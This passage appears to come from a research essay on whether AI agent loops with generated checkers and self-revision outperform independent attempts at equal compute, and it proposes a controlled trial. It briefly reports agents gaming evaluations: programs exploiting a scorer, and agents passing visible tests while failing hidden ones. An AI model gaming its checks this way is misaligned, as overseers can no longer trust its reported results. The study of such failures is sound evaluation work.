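People hope generated checkers will work because of an old idea in computing, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, most people can check a completed sudoku faster than they could solve it. If most tasks are like this, a model can write checkers for work it couldn't do itself.

One TB-Science task fits this idea well. Sensors around the edge of a plate send ultrasonic waves to each other, and damage changes the signals that pass near it. The worker has to write a program that locates damage, but receives only a recording of a healthy plate. Veritas had no recording of a damaged plate either, so its checker picks a point, alters the healthy signals on every path within 2 centimetres of it, and runs the worker's program on the result. It does this for three points and requires an answer within 3 centimetres of each. Because the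 checker places the simulated damage itself, the agent could write the checker without knowing how to locate damage. The checker gave the right verdict on all six attempts, including rejecting a placeholder that always answered with the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's checker passed the placeholder because it tested only whether the answer was a valid point.

Wang and colleagues argue that for coding agents, checking a program has become harder than writing one. Models produce complex programs easily, but a checker can only approximate what the user wants, and users often can't state all of it until they see something wrong. Wang and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. This rules out a perfect universal checker, but not a useful one for a particular task.

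Their stronger point is about knowing what to check, as an airline task from τ²-bench shows. A customer with silver membership books a basic economy ticket and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. Counting the bags in the booking takes one line of code, but the correct number, one, comes from an airline policy that the agent writing the checker never saw. Plain Claude Code searched the database, found no bags on any basic economy booking, and wrote a checker that required zero, so it rejected the correct booking. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a library rule implying that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy, and correctly guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer.

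Part of the difficulty was now in assembling the library. Without it, Veritas's agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.472. The airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so the library might have nothing as relevant for a new kind of business. Still, a company could write down its policies once and use them to check thousands of tasks, which is much less work than writing a checker for each. Written policies don't cover preferences that nobody has recorded, such as whether a host would rather eat at 5:30.

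In other tasks the requirement is clear, but checking an answer means solving the task. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must find which positions in six proteins have a certain property, and the official test accepts only the exact answer. Two makers' own harnesses produced checkers that relied on a guessed answer, and both rejected the reference solution. Veritas's checkers tested little more than whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They judged all seven test attempts correctly, but the wrong attempts had missing or damaged files. A correctly formatted answer listing the wrong positions could have passed.

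Checking therefore seems to be easier than doing when the task states what counts as success and a program can test for it without already having the answer. If some requirements can't be tested this way, a checker could at least report that it hasn't tested them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for checks that state what they cover, because a passing test can make an agent overconfident. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions for a checker to treat work as unfinished if a requirement is ambiguous and the agent may have misread it.

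In an early version of Veritas, the agent had to list the requirements that no available evidence could settle. Zhang and colleagues found these lists informative, but requiring them didn't improve agreement enough to meet their standard for keeping a change. A loop could instead show the list to the user before work starts, while the user's answers can still change the result.

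## The loop against the same computing spent another way

A loop that drafts a dinner plan, checks it and revises it three times uses several times as much computing as a single draft. If the final plan is better, the extra computing may be part of the reason. The same computing could instead be used for one attempt with longer reasoning, several separate plans with the best chosen by a vote or a checker, or a single plan from a stronger model. A fair test gives the loop and these alternatives the same amount of computing.

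### When the true answer decides when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that a loop can easily look better than it is. They had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, as in some earlier studies, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

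| | One answer | Stops at the true answer | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping the loop once it reaches the correct answer means that a revision can never spoil a correct result, but it also lets guessing raise the score. The common-sense questions have five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options, twice if necessary, would raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9 percent without any reasoning.

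Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's solutions and revise their own. After two rounds, which produced nine answers per question, debate scored 83.0 percent on school mathematics. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. Huang and colleagues found a flaw in Self-Refine's test of writing sentences with required words, where the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. With a better first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revising lowered the score to 75.1.

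*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reported that simple retry strategies matched the best agent designs on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises on which Reflexion had done well. Reflexion cost over 50 percent more than one of these strategies.

### Repairing a result or starting again

Suppose a checker has correctly rejected a result. The loop then tries to repair it, and succeeds at the fix rate *r*. The agent could instead start again. If both take the same amount of computing, repair is better only when *r* is higher than the chance that a fresh attempt at that task would succeed.

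After a failure, a fresh attempt usually has a lower chance of success than the agent's average, because failures are more common on hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of each. Its average success rate is 50 percent, but a fresh attempt after a failure succeeds only 18 percent of the time. A loop that fixes 30 percent of failures would then do better than starting again.

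A repair can also use what the check found. An agent that learns the groceries cost $92 knows how much to cut. But if the only feedback is the model's opinion of its own menu, a repair has little more to go on than a fresh attempt, and it starts with the old menu's mistakes.

### Revising without outside information

Later work has largely confirmed the 2023 result for models that receive no outside feedback. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that seven methods generated on mathematics problems, then compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, though only two of those results remained significant under the strictest statistical correction. On competition problems, the largest model scored 66.7 percent with Self-Refine, the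 same as with a single attempt, which used a fifth as many tokens. A majority vote that used as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 73.0 percent.

Mirzaei also had each model pick the best of its own eight answers, and compared its pick with the most common of the eight. The most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher than the pick with the two smaller models, but only 1 or 2 points higher with the largest, a difference that could be chance. The largest model mostly picked the most common answer. When it picked a different one and one of the two was right, the most common answer was usually the right one.

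These models had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models on competition mathematics. It also found that the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking a model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. Training can change the result. In *PAG* (2025), a small model trained to correct itself did better with a vote over eight corrected answers than over 32 uncorrected ones.

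Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which two reports or dinner plans almost never do. For such work, someone or something has to pick one of the answers instead. Mirzaei acknowledges that self-criticism may do better when compared with this method, which is weaker than voting.

More rounds don't rescue a loop whose checker is unreliable. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, measured accuracy after successive rounds on nine sets of questions. Their models were old ones: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Llama averaged 64.2 percent with one attempt, and the table gives its average when different signals triggered a revision:

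| Rounds | The true answer | The model's uncertainty | A question testing the answer | The model's own criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.5% | 64.2% | 56.6% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 63.7% | 57.4% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 75.5% | 60.1% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

The scores in the first column are inflated, as Huang and colleagues' were, because telling a model that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right answer. The other columns use signals that a real loop could have, and none ended with a higher score than the single attempt.

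The damage came from fixing few wrong answers and spoiling many right ones. On a hard arithmetic set, GPT-3.5 fixed 9 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 14 percent of its right ones over four rounds guided by uncertainty. Li and colleagues' own method throws away a rejected answer and starts again once, using stored examples of similar mistakes. It fixed 39 percent and spoiled 4 percent. With the same examples, starting again reached 64.0 percent accuracy, while editing the old answer reached 53.6 percent. However, comparing this method with the others isn't a comparison at equal computing, because a stronger model had prepared the examples.

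### Revising with a test or a simulator

Outside feedback can reverse the result. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks. The attempts were either independent, with one picked at the end, or in sequence, with each building on the last.

| Average over three models | No outside feedback | Official tests after each attempt |
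|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. On the paper's other measure, independent attempts lead by 82.0 to 76.9 percent, but that measure seems to use the best of the independent attempts and the average of the attempts in the sequence. The loop checked its work with the same tests that set the final score, so it had a perfect checker, which few users would have.

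The same experiment allows a rough comparison with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which solved 75.3 percent in one attempt. Without the tests, five rounds raised GPT-5.4 mini from 59.4 to 61.8 percent. With the tests, it solved 77.6 percent within five attempts, slightly more than GPT-5.4. The paper doesn't give the prices of these runs, so we can't tell which model gave better results for the money.

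*AnalogPortBench* (2026) tests more recent models on adapting analog circuits to a new manufacturing process, using a checker that engineers have in practice, a circuit simulator. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol each solved over half of the feasible tasks in three attempts with simulator feedback, but only about a third with the best of three independent attempts. Longer reasoning also helped these two models, but weaker models gained little or nothing from it, even with up to 4.6 times the tokens. Simulator feedback helped every model.

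An exact score doesn't always give revision an advantage, though. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-examined 600 runs of evolutionary search. In this method, which is related to autoresearch, a model builds on its best earlier programs. When the methods were compared by number of programs, evolutionary search had used about six times as much computing as independent sampling. With equal tokens, and without programs that exploited the scorer, its lead over independent sampling was 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. The three large leads all came from one task.

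The content of the feedback may also matter less than it seems. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two models wrote software tests over three rounds. Compared with fresh attempts, real feedback lowered one model's score by 6.1 points and raised the other's by 2.7. Placebo feedback, which didn't reflect how the tests had behaved, lowered the first model's score by 6.2 points and raised the second's by 3.2. Without the placebo comparison, the second model's gain would have looked like evidence for the loop.

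Notes about past failures also have mixed effects. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain retries, allowing up to six attempts and stopping at the first success. On WebShop, the simulated shop where Shinn and colleagues had seen no improvement, Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success from 39 to 55 percent but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50 to 46 percent. A note can keep the agent focused on the wrong explanation, while a fresh attempt may happen to find a different product that works. When a model divided the remaining attempts between the most likely fix and different approaches, it beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points. Bai and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts but did not match the number of tokens.

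### Self-checks that a search kept and dropped

Parashar and colleagues' search for better harnesses, which discarded reviewers of finished answers on two memory benchmarks, did the same on programming tasks. Parashar and colleagues recorded what each check cost compared with running Claude Code alone:

| Check on finished code | Relative cost | Result in development |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary that wrote tests to break the code | 18 to 43 times the tokens | Two tasks improved |
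| An auditor that ran difficult cases | 3.2 times the tokens | One task improved, but no clear gain over six |
| A separate reviewer | 2.1 times | Found real bugs, but improved no hidden test result and led to a new failure |
| The agent's own check of each requirement | 1.9 times | Two tasks improved, others got worse |

The adversary uses 18 times as many tokens as a single attempt, so it would have to beat the best of 18 fresh attempts to be worth using. Some of the agent's checks calculated the expected answer with the same formula as the code they were checking.

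The check that the search kept is much cheaper. Before an agent repairs an existing file, it must write down what has to remain true and prepare a script to test it. The harness containing this check raised the share of hidden tests passed from 63.7 to 70.3 percent on eight new tasks, at 1.03 times the cost. The check may account for little of the gain, because the harness's repair instructions already told the agent to do both.

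Runs with the checks switched off provide better evidence. In a game where the agent must discover hidden rules, the harness normally tests each proposed rule against all recorded observations. Without this test, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1. On questions about long conversations, removing the checks lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 73.2 percent. In both cases, the checks accounted for about half of the harness's improvement over the original. However, an early version of the rule check, used alone, let the agent submit an answer in only two of six games because the agent couldn't write rules that would pass.

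Parashar and colleagues list a comparison with repeated attempts at an equal budget as an experiment still to run. Dastidar estimates that recalculation added 1.5 points to Leni's spreadsheet score, but that estimate also lacks this comparison.

### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies ran one unchanged loop on both personal and professional tasks against alternatives that used the same amount of computing. A trial that did so would first freeze the loop, including its prompts, its stopping rules and its procedure for choosing or writing a checker. The loop could write a new check for each task, but nobody could adjust the loop to suit a particular kind of task. The trial would also need tasks that were not used to develop the loop, because Wang and colleagues found that a harness an agent had revised using 45 tasks did no better than the original on 34 others.

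People who had not seen the loop would supply ten kinds of task, such as repairing code, building a financial model, writing a research brief, designing a page, raising signups, booking a trip and resolving a billing dispute. Each kind would have an outcome measure hidden from the agent and the loop, since agents can score almost perfectly on visible tests and still fail hidden ones. Hidden tests could grade the code, professionals could compare the briefs without knowing their source, and signup pages could be tested on real visitors. For errands, users would record their preferences beforehand and judge the booking itself. Test accounts would keep failed attempts from costing real deposits.

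Every task would go to six methods:

| Method | What comparing it with the frozen loop would show |
|---|---|
| The frozen loop | |
| One long attempt | Whether the loop beats simply continuing |
| Independent attempts, picked by the loop's own checker | Whether revising beats starting again |
| The same loop with feedback from an unrelated task | Whether the content of the feedback matters |
| One attempt by a stronger model | Whether a better model is a better use of the money |
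| A loop with a checker made by hand for each kind of task | What is lost by using a general checker |

All six would have the same budget in dollars, including the cost of writing and running checks. The researchers would report the labour behind the handmade checkers separately. They would also have to tell every agent its budget or tell none. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) argues that an agent's budget and being told about it may each affect its behaviour.

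The harness would save every version of the work so that graders could score it later, much as Luo and colleagues did with first solutions. The researchers could then report three kinds of error separately:

- *False acceptance*: the loop passes a version that fails the hidden measure.
- *Needless revision*: the loop sends back a version that was already good enough. The report should include how often the next version is worse.
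- *Stopping errors*: the loop gives up on a task that another method completes, exhausts its budget after producing a good version, or returns a worse version than one it already had.

Studies should also report how often the loop revises anything. With the smallest model Mirzaei tested, Reflexion marked every first answer correct and never retried, so its score was that of a single attempt.

Detecting a 10-point difference on one kind of task would take about 230 tasks, if two methods gave different results on 30 percent of them. Testing six methods on ten kinds of task would then take 13,800 runs. A much smaller trial could easily miss a real effect. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found no significant advantage for detailed feedback over blind retries, but its test had only 11 percent power. The signup pages would be the hardest part, because they would need 43 million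 visits at the 31,200 visitors per version calculated earlier. The researchers would have to use fewer pages or look only for large effects.

The results would support a general loop if the loop beat both the long attempt and the independent attempts on most kinds of task, including some where people judge the outcome, and clearly harmed performance on none. Real feedback would also have to work better than unrelated feedback, and the check would have to pass wrong results rarely enough for users to act on a pass.

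If independent attempts did as well with the same amount of computing, the gains credited to looping would come from the extra computing. Gains only on tasks that a program can test would support using loops for those tasks, but would count against the claim that one loop can handle many kinds of task. If gains on other tasks appeared only with handmade checkers, the control code would be general but the checker would not. Clearly worse results on one kind of task would refute the claim that the loop can run unchanged on that kind.

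Rerunning the frozen loop with a newer model would separate progress in models from the value of the loop. If the success rates of the loop and the single long attempt both rose from 50 to 70 percent, the trial would show only that the model had improved.
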